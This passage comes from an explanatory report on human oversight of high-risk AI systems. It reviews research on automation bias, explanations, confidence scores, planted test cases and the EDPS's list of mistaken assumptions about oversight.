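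The managers in the test also know that someone is watching them, and they have three minutes per application. An employer may allow thirty seconds, and its staff may fear trouble if they overrule the tool, as Polish job counsellors did. Test results should therefore include the time per case, the reviewers' experience and the share of errors, so that deployers can see how far their conditions differ. Langer and colleagues suggest that reliable advice may have to come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. This would also spare small providers from starting from nothing, and it fits Laux and Ruschemeier's call for standards that refer to current research.

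### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are the feature providers are most likely to add, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw recommendations with explanations did no better than people who saw the recommendations alone.

Some explanations lead people to make worse decisions. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the system recommended the wrong drug and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose correctly less often. Longer explanations can also mislead. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that they made people more confident in a model's answers even when the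 answers were no more accurate.

The EDPS also cites more encouraging research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), which suggests that explanations can reduce automation bias when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right. The antidepressant experiment also used simple explanations, so simplicity alone does not explain the different results. A likely reason is that only some explanations let people check the answer. A manager can quickly compare a score with a highlighted passage in a CV, but cannot check a fluent sentence of reasons as quickly.

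The EDPS also recommends that systems show confidence scores. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that such scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make their decisions more accurate. To correct a model when they rightly distrust it, people also need knowledge that it lacks.

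Confidence scores are easy to display, and a provider can check them without recruiting reviewers. About nine in ten outputs scored at 90% should be correct. Low scores can draw reviewers' attention to some errors, but other errors get high scores. These look like correct outputs, and reviewers who rely on the scores may check them less carefully than they would without scores.

### Judging first, and warnings

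Some designs make people think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call these "cognitive forcing functions" in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, and some participants got advice from a simulated AI system. In one design, participants had to decide before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked.

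These designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This is a commercial problem for a provider whose customers choose between products after a short demonstration. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more than people who do not, so a deployer cannot assume that the designs will help every reviewer equally.

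The main drawback is the extra time. If a first judgement takes one minute, a manager with 400 applications needs almost seven extra hours. If the software asks for one only in the 40 most doubtful cases, the manager needs 40 extra minutes. Committing to an answer first also protects only partly, because many participants in the face-matching experiment still gave up correct answers once they saw the computer's.

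Warnings about automation bias are cheaper, and some evidence suggests that teaching people about it works. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues studied individuals and two-person crews on simulated flight tasks. Training about the bias made people follow wrong advice less often but did not help them notice problems the system had not flagged. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals, so a second person watching the same display may add little.

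Letting users experience failures may work better than telling them about failures. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with only 24 participants in a simulated process plant, some of whom encountered rare failures of a decision aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although the training did not eliminate the risk. The EDPS likewise recommends that training include examples of system failures and how to respond to them. A provider could supply these with a forced error mode, which would build the awareness that Article 14(4)(b) requires better than a paragraph in the manual.

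### Planted items in daily work

To keep overseers of automated systems alert, the EDPS recommends threat image projection, a method used in airport security. X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, at unpredictable moments. Screeners then learn at once whether they found or missed it.

Research on rare targets gives a reason to expect a benefit. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, although they can still tell targets from other objects equally well. Several attempts to correct this failed, but interrupting the work with short periods of frequent targets and feedback helped. Because this makes people more willing to report a target, it can also increase false reports, so false overrides may rise along with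 detections.

Planted items also address the problem that test results may not carry over to the deployer's workplace, because they measure detection there. If a manager reviews 100 applications a day and two of them are fictional, the employer has 50 test results after 25 working days, and the tests take up 2% of the manager's time. An employer that raised the workload could notice within a few months if detection had fallen since.

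AESIA nevertheless wants providers to allow forced errors only in test environments, because an error planted in live operation could cause a real one. The risk is serious if the system changes a real patient's insulin dose, but much smaller with a fictional applicant, whom the software can remove as soon as the manager has answered. A provider should therefore plant whole fictional cases and make sure no real decision depends on them. Convincing fictional cases take work to produce, and reviewers may learn to recognise them.

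Constant testing can also make a dull job feel hostile, especially if managers use the results to punish people. Faas and colleagues found that overseers wanted to understand their role clearly, see how the AI decides, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with colleagues. The researchers developed twelve considerations for interface design from these wishes and from research on what makes work satisfying. Participants built only paper interfaces, so it is not yet known whether following the considerations would raise the detection rate.

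### Do people and AI do better together?

A test of human oversight needs to compare the person and the system working together with each of them working alone. A high detection rate is a small achievement if either alone would have made fewer errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made this comparison in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

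They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
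| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird images correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, which involved detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice.

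The finding for creating content is less certain, because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks and the 95% interval for them includes zero. The meta-analysis also found no significant effect of showing explanations or confidence scores, which is another reason not to rely on these features alone.

These averages are evidence against the assumption that adding a person makes a system safer, especially for high-risk systems, because most of them support decisions. As AI systems improve, more of these decisions will fall into the group where the AI is better alone, which is where combining it with a person gave the worst results.

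But the experiments mostly measured average performance, which counts minor and serious errors alike. Many also had people review every case, whereas the Swedish screening trial did well by using AI to decide which cases needed a second radiologist. The meta-analysis is therefore stronger evidence against routine review of every output than against human oversight in general.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to April 2025 to examine why people rely too much on AI. It found that this bias depends on a combination of factors, including professional experience, knowledge of AI and how much effort it takes to verify an answer. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. A provider that tests its interface only on experts may therefore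 miss the users most at risk, as the mammography results also suggest.

### The EDPS's twelve mistaken assumptions

Interface features alone cannot make human oversight effective. The EDPS's 2025 briefing describes twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, covering the technology, the overseers and how the two interact. Several are already familiar, such as the beliefs that automation does not influence human judgement and that people and machines always do better together. The table shows five others, each with an example and a remedy from the briefing.

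| Mistaken assumption | What happened | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system will hand over when a case is unusual | A British symptom checker, Babylon, failed to detect some serious conditions, such as heart attacks | Make the system check whether it can handle the case, and alert a person if not |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that lowered about 40% of English pupils' predicted grades in 2020 | Let overseers override without fear of consequences |
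| Oversight makes up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it | Test and improve the system before use |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in a tool that predicts partner violence | Give clear instructions and practise with failures |
| Overseers want to protect the people affected | Australian officials processed automated debt notices under targets that rewarded volume | Change the targets, and involve affected people in the design |

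A provider can supply the first remedy and much of the third. The others depend mainly on the organisation that uses the system.

The EDPS also proposes regular outside audits to examine how much overseers depend on the system, whether they should see its output before or after making their own judgement, and whether they receive too many alerts. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Planting errors in the recommendations would show whether police also follow incorrect ones.

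If there are too many decisions to review each one, the EDPS suggests checking a sample, with more checks in risky or uncertain cases. The sample must cover different groups of people, because a system can work well on average and fail for a minority. Sampling usually finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, so it suits decisions that an organisation can still correct.

The briefing also describes Laux's proposal that organisations plan for overseers being biased or mistaken. They would justify each system in writing, rotate the people who supervise it, let several people decide together, limit each body's powers, allow court challenges, and publish the results of oversight tests. The EDPS wants shared measures of how well overseers detect and correct errors, so that providers, deployers and regulators can compare test results.

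The EDPS argues that organisations should reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, even if test results are good. On this view, an employer should not score applicants' "enthusiasm" even if a manager would catch every error in the scores.
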